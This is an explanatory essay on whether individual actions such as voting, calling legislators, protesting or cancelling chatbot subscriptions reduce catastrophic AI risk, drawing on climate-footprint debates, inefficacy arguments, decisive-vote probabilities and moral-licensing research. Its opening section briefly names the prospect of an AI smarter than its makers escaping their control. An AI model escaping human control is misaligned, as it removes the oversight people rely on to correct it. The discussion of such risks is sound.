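# What ordinary individuals can do to reduce catastrophic AI risk

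## The debate over individual action and the routes from one person to AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, trace it to four sources. People may deliberately use AI to do great harm, for instance to design a pathogen. Competing companies and states may deploy unsafe systems even though none of them benefits in the end. Organisations that build AI may have accidents or have a dangerous system stolen. And an AI more intelligent than its makers may escape their control. The worst of these outcomes, those from which humanity could not recover, are called "existential".

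Few actors decide how AI development goes. A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable models. They depend on specialised chips from a handful of factories and answer to a few governments, above all those of the United States and China. An ordinary individual, meaning someone who holds no decision-making post in an AI company or government and cannot donate millions, controls none of this and can only hope to influence someone who does.

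The same concentration makes the technology unusually easy to govern, if a government wants to. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) estimates that a few thousand people have the know-how to pursue superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The work also takes tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which sit in enormous buildings at known locations. Wiblin argues that a US government that made the matter its top priority could stop a race with little difficulty, and could then bring China along through technical briefings, concessions, threats or, as a last resort, sabotage. Ordinary people have a role because the matter is not yet a top priority. Wiblin notes that large majorities in several countries already want more careful development, but people do not rank the issue high among their concerns, and politicians know it. The argument is coherent,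 but its last steps are difficult, because even a frightened government would have to find a policy that works and a way to hold a rival power to it.

### The advice now in circulation

Wiblin writes for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours and addresses readers who cannot switch to working on AI risk full time. Wiblin's list of seven projects begins with talking to friends, family and colleagues, posting on social media, and contacting elected representatives. Two campaigning groups maintain similar pages. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international "off-switch" for hazardous AI projects, has *Take Action*, and PauseAI, a movement for a global pause in AI development, has *Take action*. The advice in these sources and some newer posts falls into seven categories: consuming, talking, contacting lawmakers, protesting, voting, donating and working.

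MIRI makes talking about AI risk the primary call to action for many readers, and Wiblin puts it first, arguing that people take their cues about what is sensible from those they trust. A group chat where the person posting has some standing would do. MIRI prefers channels that scale, such as a podcast with hundreds of listeners, and warns against letting the subject turn partisan. The groups differ on tone. PauseAI tells supporters to leave out hedges and caveats unless someone asks, while MIRI wants them to acknowledge that the future of AI is very uncertain but argue that this does not excuse doing nothing. Wiblin gives a further reason to post on social media. He says bot accounts flood X with posts in favour of an AI race, though he does not know who pays for them, and that only large numbers of real people can correct the impression this leaves on journalists and officials.

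PauseAI calls emails to politicians "completely overpowered" and tells persuasive people that the most important thing they can do is convince one person in their government to work towards a pause. It also asks people to sign petitions, hand out flyers, and join or organise protests.

Voting gets less attention than one might expect. Neither MIRI nor PauseAI mentions it on its action page, and it comes up mainly in writing about general politics. *Chop Wood, Carry Water 9/10* (2026), an issue of Jess Craven's newsletter of daily political tasks, covered both the danger of human extinction from AI and election work for a candidate in Maine. Craven blamed lobbying money for Congress's inaction on AI and saw the same paralysis over climate change.

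MIRI names eight other groups that take donations. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Vael Gates (2026) calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates used to do such advocacy full time, and the groups in the roundup mostly wrote their own descriptions, so the roundup largely reflects the views of people who have been involved in the work.

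Organisations in the field disagree about what work to recommend. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* suggests several paths, including technical safety research, governance and security. PauseAI advises newcomers to alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) to consider campaigning instead, unless they are extremely skilled, because a new career in the field would take too long to produce results. MIRI still thinks alignment research is worth doing, but considers it very unlikely to succeed and puts policy first.

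Advice on reducing AI risk rarely concerns consumption. MIRI and PauseAI do not ask anyone to cancel a chatbot subscription. The closest example is in *Simple habbits to reduce AI risk*, where Ihor Kendiukhov (2026) advises people in AI safety to use up all the tokens they have paid for (the units in which companies meter the use of AI models) rather than give any back to the developers. This is individual action, in which a person changes their own consumption or conduct in the hope of helping, without organising anyone else. Most of the other advice concerns collective action, in which people act together to change a law, a company's policy or public opinion. In the climate debate, most advice was for a long time about individual action.

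### The carbon footprint and the quarrel it started

A personal carbon footprint is the amount of greenhouse gas a person's way of life emits. The oil company BP made the idea famous but did not invent it. Victoria Clayton recounts in *Are You a Climate Culprit?* that William Rees and Mathis Wackernagel devised a broader "ecological footprint" at the University of British Columbia in the early 1990s, to compare what people, cities and countries take from nature with what nature can regenerate. In July 2000, BP's chief executive, John Browne, launched a $200 million campaign to present the company as moving "beyond petroleum". The advertising agency Ogilvy & Mather then pitched a calculator that people could use to work out their own footprint, and BP's health and safety department supplied the data.

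BP's 2004 press advert *What on earth is a carbon footprint?* told readers that everybody has one, gave a load of laundry and the drive to school as examples, and sent them to BP's website to measure their household's. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) reports that nearly 300,000 people completed the calculator that year. Google searches for the term were close to zero before the campaign, but by 2008 they at times neared the top of Google's scale.

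The climate scientist Michael Mann regards all this as deflection. He says BP and its allies spent years disputing climate science and, when that became indefensible, recast the problem as one of personal responsibility, which drew attention away from taxes and regulation. When he listed the industry's tactics for Scientific American, he put deflection first, ahead of delay and division. He told Science Friday that the method dates back to the "crying Indian", a 1971 American television advert against litter.

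BP's motives are harder to establish than its actions. A former account executive on the campaign told Clayton that the idea was to get people talking about how BP was confronting climate change, which sounds like ordinary image-building. BP's spokesman said the company had neither documents nor staff who could explain the decision. The company's spending counts against it, since staff of a US House committee found that low-carbon investment made up only 2.3 percent of BP's capital expenditure between 2010 and 2018. A campaign can deflect attention whatever its makers intended, but showing that this one did would require separate evidence. A rise in searches for "carbon footprint" shows that the idea spread, but it doesn't show that support for regulation fell.

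The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein turned the complaint into a general theory. In what they call the i-frame, a social problem is a matter of individuals' thoughts and behaviour; in the s-frame, it is a matter of the rules, norms and institutions in which individuals act. A footprint calculator is an i-frame remedy for climate change, and a carbon tax is an s-frame one. Both men spent years designing i-frame remedies and now think the effort was largely a mistake, partly because the effects are small. They cite an analysis of 126 randomised trials by two American "nudge units", with 23 million participants, which found an average effect of 1.4 percent, compared with 8.7 percent for trials published in academic journals. Publication bias, in which studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, accounts for about 70 percent of the gap. Small effects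 worry them less than crowding out, in which a small measure lowers support for a larger one. They also argue that corporations promote the i-frame in public while lobbying hard over the rules.

Their most instructive example is a nudge that changed people's behavior as intended but left the energy mix the same. In a Swiss field trial, energy suppliers put customers on a more expensive green electricity tariff unless they opted out, and over 85 percent of the households stayed on it for years. But the suppliers reallocated existing green power to these customers instead of adding more, so Chater and Loewenstein expect the effect on emissions to be slight.

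Chater and Loewenstein are writing about the design of policy, and their argument gives citizens no reason not to act. Someone who spends a Saturday lobbying for a carbon tax is an individual pursuing an s-frame remedy. Chater and Loewenstein also allow that the two approaches can work together, as warning labels and tobacco taxes have against smoking, and that many system-level policies fail or backfire.

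The philosophers Michael Brownstein, Daniel Kelly and Alex Madva reject the choice between individual and systemic change. They argue that systems change only when enough individuals act to change them, and that what individuals do depends on the systems around them, so each kind of change supports the other. ClimateWorks' *Debunking the false choice between individual behavior change and systems change* makes a similar argument, linking the two through social norms, which rest on many private choices. Sean Anderson, an environmental scientist whom Clayton interviewed, suggests a working compromise in which people spend at least twice as much time supporting climate policies and the lawmakers behind them as they spend on the calculator.

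Both camps want the system to change, so they are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. They disagree about whether taking a small individual action makes a person more or less likely to support systemic change, which is an empirical question. One reason to fear that it makes them less likely is moral licensing, the tendency to behave less well after doing something good.

Only some of this applies to AI. A household that burns less gas reduces emissions, if only slightly, but a person who gives up a chatbot does not directly reduce the hazard. Mann's charge also fits poorly, because the AI action lists come from campaigners who want strict controls, not from frontier developers hoping to avoid them. The problem with the Swiss tariff does apply, since people could follow every item on PauseAI's page without changing any decision by governments or developers.

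### A test for any action

MIRI warns its readers against the reasoning "Something must be done, and this is something, so this must be done." Avoiding that mistake means asking four things of an action. Which decision-maker must it reach? What has to happen in between, and afterwards, for the risk to fall? What evidence is there for each of those steps? And what would have happened anyway? The answer to the last gives the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the person not acted. For a single hoped-for outcome it comes to

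P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

The steps need separate evidence because their probabilities multiply. If an action works only when four steps happen in order, and each has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the action has a one-in-sixteen chance of working. Even with excellent evidence for three of the steps, the action fails if the fourth doesn't happen.

*We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (Ben AI Safety, 2026), which describes a current campaign, asks Californians to call their state representatives in support of recommendations that reached the governor's office on November 18. These include a cap on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI), the shutdown of dangerous models, and auditors inside AI companies. Ben AI Safety thinks the recommendations will probably become law if Californians make 23,552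 calls by May 1, 2027.

The decision-makers here are state legislators and then the governor. Calls have to grow from 50 at the start of December to 818 by February and 23,552 by May. Legislators' offices have to take note of them, enough legislators have to change their votes, and the governor has to sign. The law must then slow the developers down rather than merely send the work elsewhere, and the delay must make a catastrophe less likely. Ben AI Safety bases the link between calls and a new law on an online model of messaging campaigns, scaled to a state of about 40 million people. No such model could justify a figure as precise as 23,552. Ben AI Safety also gives no estimate of the chance that the recommendations become law with no calls at all. If that chance were 50 percent and the calls raised it to 60, the campaign would have added ten percentage points, and each caller a very small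 part of that.

The other kinds of action have chains of their own, and they break in different places.

| Action | Decision-maker it must reach | Steps in between | What might have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consuming | Executives of a frontier developer | Enough customers leave; the company connects the loss with safety; it changes its conduct | Other customers or investors make up the money |
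| Talking | Lawmakers, by way of voters | The listener's views or priorities shift; the listener acts or tells others; politicians notice | News about AI persuades the listener |
| Contacting lawmakers | A legislator | Staff pass the message on; the legislator changes position; the law binds developers | The legislator already held that position |
| Protesting | Lawmakers or company executives | The press covers the protest; onlookers sympathise; those in charge respond | Existing public concern has the same result |
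| Voting | The winning candidate | Votes change who wins; the winner acts on AI | The same candidate wins |
| Donating | Whoever the recipient group tries to influence | The money pays for extra work; the work reaches its target | Another donor fills the gap |
| Working | Managers, regulators or fellow researchers | The person gets the post; others adopt the work | Someone equally good takes the post |

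An action is "mainly reassuring" if it feels effective but lacks evidence at a necessary step. The label describes the current evidence, so the action may still work, and a good study could remove the label. How much evidence a person should want also depends on how much the action demands. A slim chance of mattering may be reason enough to make a five-minute phone call, but giving up a career requires a stronger case.

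## Theory: when one person's contribution changes a collective outcome

Many people suspect that one person among millions has no chance of making a difference. Philosophers have developed this suspicion into what they call the inefficacy argument, mostly using the examples of climate change, meat-eating and elections, where many people together produce a result that none of them seems to affect alone.

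In the best-known version, Sinnott-Armstrong's *It's Not My Fault* (2005) asks whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car just for fun. Global warming comes from the emissions of billions of people over many decades, so the same floods and heatwaves happen even if this driver stays at home. *Climate change and individual responsibility* (2016), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that to blame one person's emissions for an injury in a flood thirty-five years from now, one would have to show that the flood would not have happened without them and that they were enough to cause it, and nobody can show either. Sinnott-Armstrong goes through the moral principles that might still forbid the drive, finds none that holds up, and concludes that the driver does nothing wrong, though drivers who save petrol still deserve praise and people may have good reason to condemn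 waste in public.

The same reasoning applies to most of the AI action lists. A developer trains the same models if one customer cancels a chatbot subscription, and a senator votes the same way if one constituent stays silent.

### Thresholds and buffers

The usual reply is that most contributions change nothing and a few change a great deal. Derek Parfit argued this way about voting in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, extends the argument to shopping, pollution and overfishing. Kagan's main example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. The butcher does not care whether 7, 13 or 23 birds have gone, but the 25th sale prompts a call to the supplier, and 25 more birds go through a factory farm. A shopper who has no idea where the count stands has a 1 in 25 chance of buying the bird that triggers the order. The expected effect, which is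 the size of each possible effect multiplied by its probability and then summed, is

(1/25) × 25 chickens + (24/25) × 0 chickens = 1 chicken.

The expected effect of one contribution doesn't depend on the size of the crate. If every k-th contribution triggers an effect of size k, the expected effect is (1/k) × k = 1, whether k is 25 or 10,000. Peter Singer had earlier reasoned the same way about becoming a vegetarian. A 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 100,000 birds has the same expected value as sparing ten for certain.

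The threshold reply concerns the difference a person might make, discounted by the probability of making it. This differs from giving everyone an equal share of the credit, which Kagan rejects. Suppose five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. An equal share would credit each of them with five lives, even though any one of them could have left to save somebody else and the 25 would still have lived.

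Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, accepts that thresholds exist but denies that the chance of hitting one is 1/k. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to a neighbour who burns them for heat. If sales went above 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month, so sale number 18,001 would add 5,000 shirts to the next month's production. For a purchase to add one shirt in expectation, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being that sale. But suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, which puts about 95 percent of months in Richard's usual range. The chance that other customers buy exactly 18,000 shirts is then about 1 in 80 billion, so buying one adds about 0.00000006 shirts to production in expectation.

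The rule that survives this objection is

expected effect = P(everyone else stops one short of the threshold) × size of the effect.

The probability is 1/k only when a person knows nothing about how close the count is to the threshold. Budolfson thinks we usually know more than that, because real supply chains contain slack. Supermarkets send out-of-date meat to dog-food plants, and ranchers who lease public land tend to graze as many cattle as their permits allow, whatever the price of beef.

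Slack does not always cancel the effect of a purchase. Kagan's butcher also keeps a reserve, reordering when five birds are left, but the chance of triggering an order is still 1 in 25 because every sale brings the next order one bird closer. Slack cancels a purchase's effect only when the count restarts regardless of sales, as it does each time the neighbour burns the leftover shirts. Budolfson supports his view of the meat trade mainly with descriptions of how ranchers and wholesalers behave, and measurements of how output responds to sales would be better evidence. Whatever those measurements showed, he would still be right that the size of a threshold alone does not determine the chance of hitting it.

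### Helping without being pivotal

A contribution is pivotal if the collective result would have been different without it. Some collective results may have no point at which a single contribution is pivotal. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) discusses Parfit's case of ten thousand people lying in the desert, in severe pain from thirst. Ten thousand others each have a pint of water to pour into a shared cart. One pint gives each sufferer one more drop, too little to feel, but if everyone pours, the pain goes away. Kagan believes that even such cases contain points at which one more contribution changes the result. Nefsky doubts this and looks for a reason to pour that does not depend on such points.

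In *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) summarises her answer, which is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making the difference to whether it occurs. *The problem of collective impact* (Asker, 2023) sets out two conditions for this. When a person acts, it must be possible both that the outcome will fail to occur partly because too few people act and that it will occur partly because enough do. Passengers who bail out a sinking ship with buckets meet both conditions, unless the ship has infallible pumps that will start just before it is too late. With such pumps, bailing is superfluous even if the buckets happen to empty the ship first.

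The account excludes contributions that only add to a total. Nefsky imagines two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars at four dollars each and gives no change. One passer-by has a five-dollar bill, another has a ten-dollar bill and a third has a quarter. The bills buy three bars between them, but the quarter buys nothing, even if its owner sincerely wants to take part. A petition signature could be like the bills or like the quarter, depending on what the recipient does with signatures.

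The account lacks a measure of how much an act helps. Asker argues that it fails by the standards Nefsky applied to its rivals, one of which was that a reason to act must be strong enough to outweigh minor inconvenience. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) raise a more practical objection in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*. People have to choose between causes and between methods, so they need to know which contribution does more good, and this requires the strength of a reason to rise and fall with the expected benefit. On this basis they favour organising, pressing decision-makers and getting out the vote in tight elections over arguing with hostile strangers on social media. They also suspect that talk of fairness and helping motivates more people than talk of tiny probabilities. That may be true, but it concerns how to recruit people,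 and someone deciding how to use one free evening still has to compare probabilities.

### The chance of deciding an election

Elections are the best place to do so, because everyone knows where the threshold is and polls show roughly how near the count will come to it. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, made the calculation for the American presidential election of 2008. Each state has a number of electoral votes, and the candidate who collects a majority of them wins, so a single voter decides the outcome only if two things happen together:

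P(decisive) = P(the state's electoral votes are needed) × P(the state is tied, given that they are needed).

They simulated the election 10,000 times from the latest polls, assuming that the states' errors were correlated because a national swing affects them all. The first probability was the share of simulations in which a state's electoral votes could settle the result. For the second, they calculated the chance of an exact tie in just those simulations, using a bell curve with thick tails to allow for surprises.

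California had an 18 percent chance of being needed but only a 1 in 100 million chance of a tie if it was needed, so a vote there had about a 1 in 560 million chance of deciding the election. New Hampshire had less than a 1 percent chance of being needed, but a 1 in 70,000 chance of a tie if it was. A vote in New Hampshire, New Mexico, Virginia or Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. The average across the country was 1 in 60 million, and in the large safe states the chance was closer to 1 in a billion.

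These figures change over the course of a race. In *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, Neyman (2024) estimated that a Pennsylvania vote had a 1 in 3 million chance of deciding the election. Neyman repeated the estimate a week before the election, when the race was still close and Pennsylvania was still the state most likely to decide it, and got about 1 in 1 million.

Some philosophers give far smaller numbers. Jason Brennan's calculation implies odds of roughly 1 in 10 to the power of 2,659 for an election the size of the 2004 presidential contest. Ord (2023), in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, traces this to a single assumption, that each voter independently has exactly a 50.5 percent chance of backing the favourite. With over a hundred million voters, the favourite's share would then almost certainly fall very close to 50.5 percent, making a tie practically impossible.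 In effect, the model assumes in advance that the election will be close but not tied, while forecasters do not know the true level of support to within half a point. In 1985, a single vote in one district decided control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had nearly two and a half million voters.

Ord offers a floor that needs hardly any data. Take a two-candidate election with n voters, in which the underdog wins with probability p, and draw the curve of probabilities over all possible vote shares. Assume only that it has one peak. Then on at least one side of the 50 percent line there is no peak, and the curve can only rise or stay level towards the middle. That side contains a total probability of at least p, spread over n/2 possible results. The value at the middle is the highest on that side, so it cannot be lower than the average:

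P(decisive) ≥ p ÷ (n/2) = 2p/n.

In an even race with n voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is at least 1/n. If the underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning, it is at least 1/(5n). In a safe state the underdog's chance is close to zero, so this minimum is too, which is why Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability*, estimates the chance of a tie in California at far below 1/n. Recounts barely change a vote's overall chance of deciding the result, because they replace a single deciding margin with a range of margins over which each extra vote slightly improves a candidate's chance of surviving the recount.

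For both Ord's voters and Richard's customers, the chance of being pivotal is the height of the probability curve at the threshold. The election is uncertain enough that the voters' curve spreads across the 50 percent line, but Richard's sales have been steady for years, so his curve stays well away from 18,001.

The value of a vote is this chance multiplied by the difference the result makes. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, halves the product, since breaking a tie replaces a coin toss and not a certain defeat. If the better candidate is worth b on average to each of N citizens, and the chance of being decisive is at least 1/N, the expected benefit is at least

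½ × (b × N) × (1/N) = b/2.

The size of the country cancels out, as the size of the crate did. A voter who cares about everyone equally should therefore vote whenever b is more than twice the cost of going to the polls. Barnett thinks this condition is often met. If one candidate would spend American federal revenue 5 percent more efficiently than the other, that alone would be worth about $500 per citizen.

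### A vote between two AI policies

Suppose one presidential candidate promises binding limits on frontier developers and the other promises to leave them alone. Let D be the difference in the chance of catastrophe if one wins rather than the other. A vote for the safer candidate lowers the risk by P(decisive) × D. If the vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of being decisive and D is one percentage point, the reduction is one in a billion. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the vote saves eight lives in expectation. Barnett's halving would make it four, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty about D.

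| Difference in catastrophe risk between the candidates | Swing state (1 in 10 million) | Average voter (1 in 60 million) | Large safe state (1 in a billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 8 lives | 1.3 lives | 0.08 lives |
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.8 lives | 0.13 lives | 0.008 lives |
| 0.01 percentage points | 0.08 lives | 0.013 lives | 0.0008 lives |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Polls and past elections provide estimates for the table's columns, but there is no comparable source for the rows. D is much harder to estimate than it looks because it depends on whether the candidates' different platforms lead to different laws, whether regulators enforce those laws, and how much enforcement reduces the risk. If the safer candidate's victory raises the chance of a strict law by 20 percentage points, regulators manage to enforce such a law half the time, and an enforced law cuts the risk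 by 2 percentage points, then D is 0.2 × 0.5 × 2, or 0.2 percentage points, and the swing-state vote is worth 1.6 lives.

The sign of D is uncertain too. Strict limits at home might let a less careful country take the lead, or they might make an international agreement possible. A voter who is 60 percent sure that a candidate would lower the risk by one point, and 40 percent sure that the candidate would raise it by one point, should again use 0.2. At 50 percent, the vote has no expected effect on AI risk, however close the election. Barnett avoids this problem by assuming a well-informed citizen, which is a larger assumption for AI policy than for a tax cut. For most voters in a close race, ignorance about D is probably a bigger obstacle than the small chance of being decisive.

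Persuading other people multiplies the effect. Gelman and colleagues estimated that an organiser who turned out 1,000 extra supporters in New Mexico in 2008 had about a 1 in 6,000 chance of swinging the presidency. Votes may also matter when they don't decide the election. A commenter on Neyman's post points out that parties study the margin of victory when they choose their next platform and candidates.

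### How AI risk differs from emissions

A resident of a country with very high energy use emits 16 or 17 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about one part in two billion of the roughly 36 billion tonnes emitted worldwide. People can cut their own emissions directly, without anyone else's agreement, and every tonne adds to the same stock in the atmosphere, whoever emits it. Even if the harm comes in steps, nobody knows where the steps lie, so the threshold reply works fairly well, and the average harm per tonne is a reasonable estimate of the expected harm from one more.

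A conversation with a chatbot adds no such unit of danger to a shared total, and giving up AI altogether reduces the risk only if losing a customer changes what developers or governments decide. One subscription is a tiny fraction of a frontier developer's revenue, and the company also plans around its investors and competitors. This case looks more like Richard's T-shirts than Kagan's crates, because a threshold may exist but probably lies far from the range in which sales fluctuate.

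Concentration is a matter of degree, and climate change also has large actors. Galvin and Harris (2014) cite research that attributes 63 percent of the warming observed before 2005 to seven countries, including 20 percent to the United States. But a national total is the sum of emissions from millions of cars, homes and factories. Governments can regulate these sources, and their owners can also cut emissions on their own. With AI, ordinary people create hardly any of the risk themselves, so almost everything they might achieve depends on someone else's decision.

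That strengthens the case for trying to influence decisions, because one decision can change the risk a lot. Suppose 10,000 people join a campaign that raises the chance of a law by one percentage point, and the law would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Together they reduce the risk by one in 10,000, or an average of one in 100 million each. That is ten times as much as the swing-state vote with the same D. The average can mislead here, as it did with the five rescuers. If a legislator's staff record only that "many" people called, the last few thousand callers may have added nothing.

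Concentrating decisions among a few people raises the stakes of each decision, but it doesn't make those people easier to reach or determine how likely an ordinary person is to influence them. Companies with a great deal of money are also trying to influence the same decisions. A citizen of a country with no frontier AI developer can help change national policy, but that policy may not change the global outcome, much as a Californian can help decide who wins the state in a presidential election, but the state may not decide who wins the presidency.

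The best argument for abstaining from AI products is that customers fund the development they fear. Their subscriptions buy chips, their numbers attract investors, and they also supply data if a company trains on their conversations. Spending on computing may have no threshold, since a little more revenue can always buy a little more computing. Suppose customers' money and data together raise the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, and 100 million customers contribute equally. The average share is then one in two billion, which is half the effect of the swing-state vote but still far from negligible.

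The figure holds only if lost revenue leads to less development. If investors replace nine-tenths of the lost revenue, the effect falls to one in 20 billion, and if the customer moves to an equally reckless rival, it falls to about zero. The effect could also be larger than the average if investors treat falling sales as a sign of further decline. Use and payment can even have opposite effects on the developer's finances, because answering questions costs the developer money.

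A moral argument for cancelling does not depend on any of these numbers. The philosopher Katz argues that a purchase contributes causally to a company's wrongdoing, and can make the buyer complicit, even when it makes no difference to what happens. Someone who accepts this has a reason to cancel in order to avoid complicity, but doing so may not reduce the risk to everyone else. Cancelling also takes little effort, so a person could cancel and call a legislator on the same afternoon, provided that cancelling does not make them less likely to call.

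## Controlled experiments: whether small actions displace larger ones

Cancelling a chatbot subscription out of concern about AI could make a person less likely to call a legislator, because they feel they have done enough, or more likely, because they now see themselves as someone who acts on AI risk. Psychologists call the first effect moral licensing and the second consistency. These are negative and positive forms of spillover, the effect of one action on a person's later actions or policy views.

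Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, describe two ways in which a good deed could license a worse one. The good deed may offset a later lapse, as a deposit in a bank account offsets a later withdrawal. Or it may be a credential that changes how a doubtful act looks, so that a manager with a record of hiring women can prefer a man for the next job without seeming sexist. The opposite effect is consistency, in which one good deed leads to another. The usual explanation is that people infer their beliefs partly from their own actions. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, give the reasoning as "If I do that action, I must like that action".

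Nobody has a reliable rule for predicting whether a good deed will lead to licensing or consistency. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, lists conditions that researchers have proposed. Licensing should follow deeds that are recent or require no sacrifice, and consistency should follow deeds that are distant or require sacrifice. Licensing should also be more likely in people who think about the progress they have made, and consistency in people who think about their commitment. Cancelling a subscription is recent and requires almost no sacrifice, so under these conditions it should lead to licensing. But Donnelly cites only one paper for each condition and calls the question poorly understood. A replication of the paper on recent deeds also failed, as Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) note in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*. In that replication, people who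 recalled a good deed gave more to charity than other participants.

### A typical licensing experiment

The psychologists Monin and Miller started this line of research in 2001, and one of their experiments shows the usual design. Participants first choose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. One applicant is clearly the best, with the highest grades and a degree from the most prestigious college. This applicant is a white woman for some participants, a Black man for others, and a white man for a control group. The other four are always white men. Participants who pick the woman or the Black man have done something that looks unprejudiced, although merit alone would explain their choice.

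Participants then read about a second job and say whom it would suit. In one version, a cement company needs someone to visit building sites and negotiate contracts, and participants say whether a man or a woman would do better. Monin and Miller found that participants who had seen the outstanding woman leaned more towards a man than the control group did.

Researchers randomly choose which participants get the opportunity to do good. People who choose to do good deeds already differ from people who don't, so simply comparing the two groups would mix that difference with the effect of the deed.

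Researchers report the result as d, the gap between the groups' average scores in units of the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread:

d = (average of the licensed group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation.

Another measure, g, is the same except for a slight correction for small samples. In most of this research, a positive number means licensing and a negative one means consistency.

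The field's founding experiment had a clear positive result. Xiao and colleagues repeated it online with 932 Americans, after publishing their analysis plan. In the version about race, the effect was close to zero (d between 0.02 and 0.08). In the version about men and women, it was clearly negative (d between −0.50 and −0.38), so participants who had seen the outstanding woman showed less preference for a man than the control group did.

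### How the estimate shrank

A 2015 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of 91 licensing studies found an average effect of d = 0.31. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the licensed group would behave worse than a randomly chosen control about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the good deed had no effect. A second meta-analysis, in 2017, found an average effect of 0.32.

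Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, reanalyzed the second dataset. They corrected mistakes, the worst of which was an effect of about 0.52 that appeared twice, as 3.2 and 3.5. They also made sure that no group of participants counted more than once. This left 76 effects with an average of 0.27.

They then looked for publication bias. A small experiment gives an imprecise result, so it reaches statistical significance only if the effect it happens to find is large. If journals prefer significant results, the small experiments in print will show larger effects than the big ones. Kuper and Bott found this pattern and fitted a line to it:

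expected effect = −0.05 + 1.36 × standard error.

The standard error, a measure of imprecision, is about 0.2 for an experiment with 100 participants in two equal groups and about 0.1 for one with 400. The line therefore predicts an effect of 0.22 in the first and 0.09 in the second. An experiment of unlimited size would have a standard error of zero, so the corrected estimate is the line's value at zero, which is −0.05.

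A second method, which estimates how much more likely significant results are to be in the dataset than non-significant ones and adjusts the average to match, gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott warn that the first method can correct too much and the second too little, and conclude that the true average is probably very small. The first method's estimate of −0.05 has a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.16, which is compatible with a small licensing effect or a small consistency effect.

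Large replications have had similar results. In a related experiment, where participants could first reject blatantly sexist statements, Monin and Miller had found an effect of d = 0.87 among men. When many laboratories repeated it with 3,134 people, the effect was 0.15. Another well-known study found that people who had bought green products then shared less money and stole more, but three replications with a total of 1,274 participants did not find this. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* tested the claim that people who write about their own good qualities then give less to charity, and did not confirm it in samples of 105, 150 and 940 participants.

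The early meta-analyses had another flaw, which correcting for publication bias would not fix. Ferguson and colleagues point out that these analyses included only experiments by researchers who expected licensing. Researchers who expected consistency had run experiments with much the same design, often called "foot in the door" experiments, in which someone agrees to a small request and then hears a larger one. In a 1979 experiment, for example, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood.

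Ferguson and colleagues combined both kinds, with 217 effects and 31,242 participants. They found reliable licensing only where the second act was a bad one, such as cheating (g = 0.25), and reliable consistency only in foot-in-the-door experiments with requests for help (g = −0.44). The concern about activism is that a person who cancels a chatbot subscription will then do less of something good, and the evidence of licensing is weakest for that outcome. An organiser who asks a supporter to sign a petition and then to phone a senator is using the foot-in-the-door design, which has most reliably produced consistency.

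### Whether anyone is watching

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, offer an explanation for the failed replications, many of which took place online, where participants fill in a form alone. Psychologists had mostly assumed that licensing protects people's self-image, in which case it should work just as well in private. Rotella and colleagues suspected that it has more to do with reputation. Earning a good name takes more effort than keeping one, so people can relax a little after impressing someone, but not after a good deed that nobody saw.

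A meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants sorted the experiments by whether anyone could see what the participants chose, then corrected the results for publication bias.

| Who could see the participant's choices | Effects | Participants | g before correction | g after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| People were nearby but did not watch | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
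| Someone watched, or would see the answers | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

In experiments where participants were watched, the results are about nine times as probable if licensing exists as if it does not, while in experiments where they were not watched, the results are about nine times as probable if it does not exist.

The figure of 0.51, however, comes from only 546 people, and its interval runs from 0.00 to 0.79. The original experiments did not randomly assign participants to be watched or left alone, and the experiments that Rotella and colleagues compared differed in other ways too, so something else about face-to-face research could explain part of the gap. The near-zero result for private acts is based on far more data, so it deserves more trust. It is also more relevant to someone who cancels a subscription at home and tells no one.

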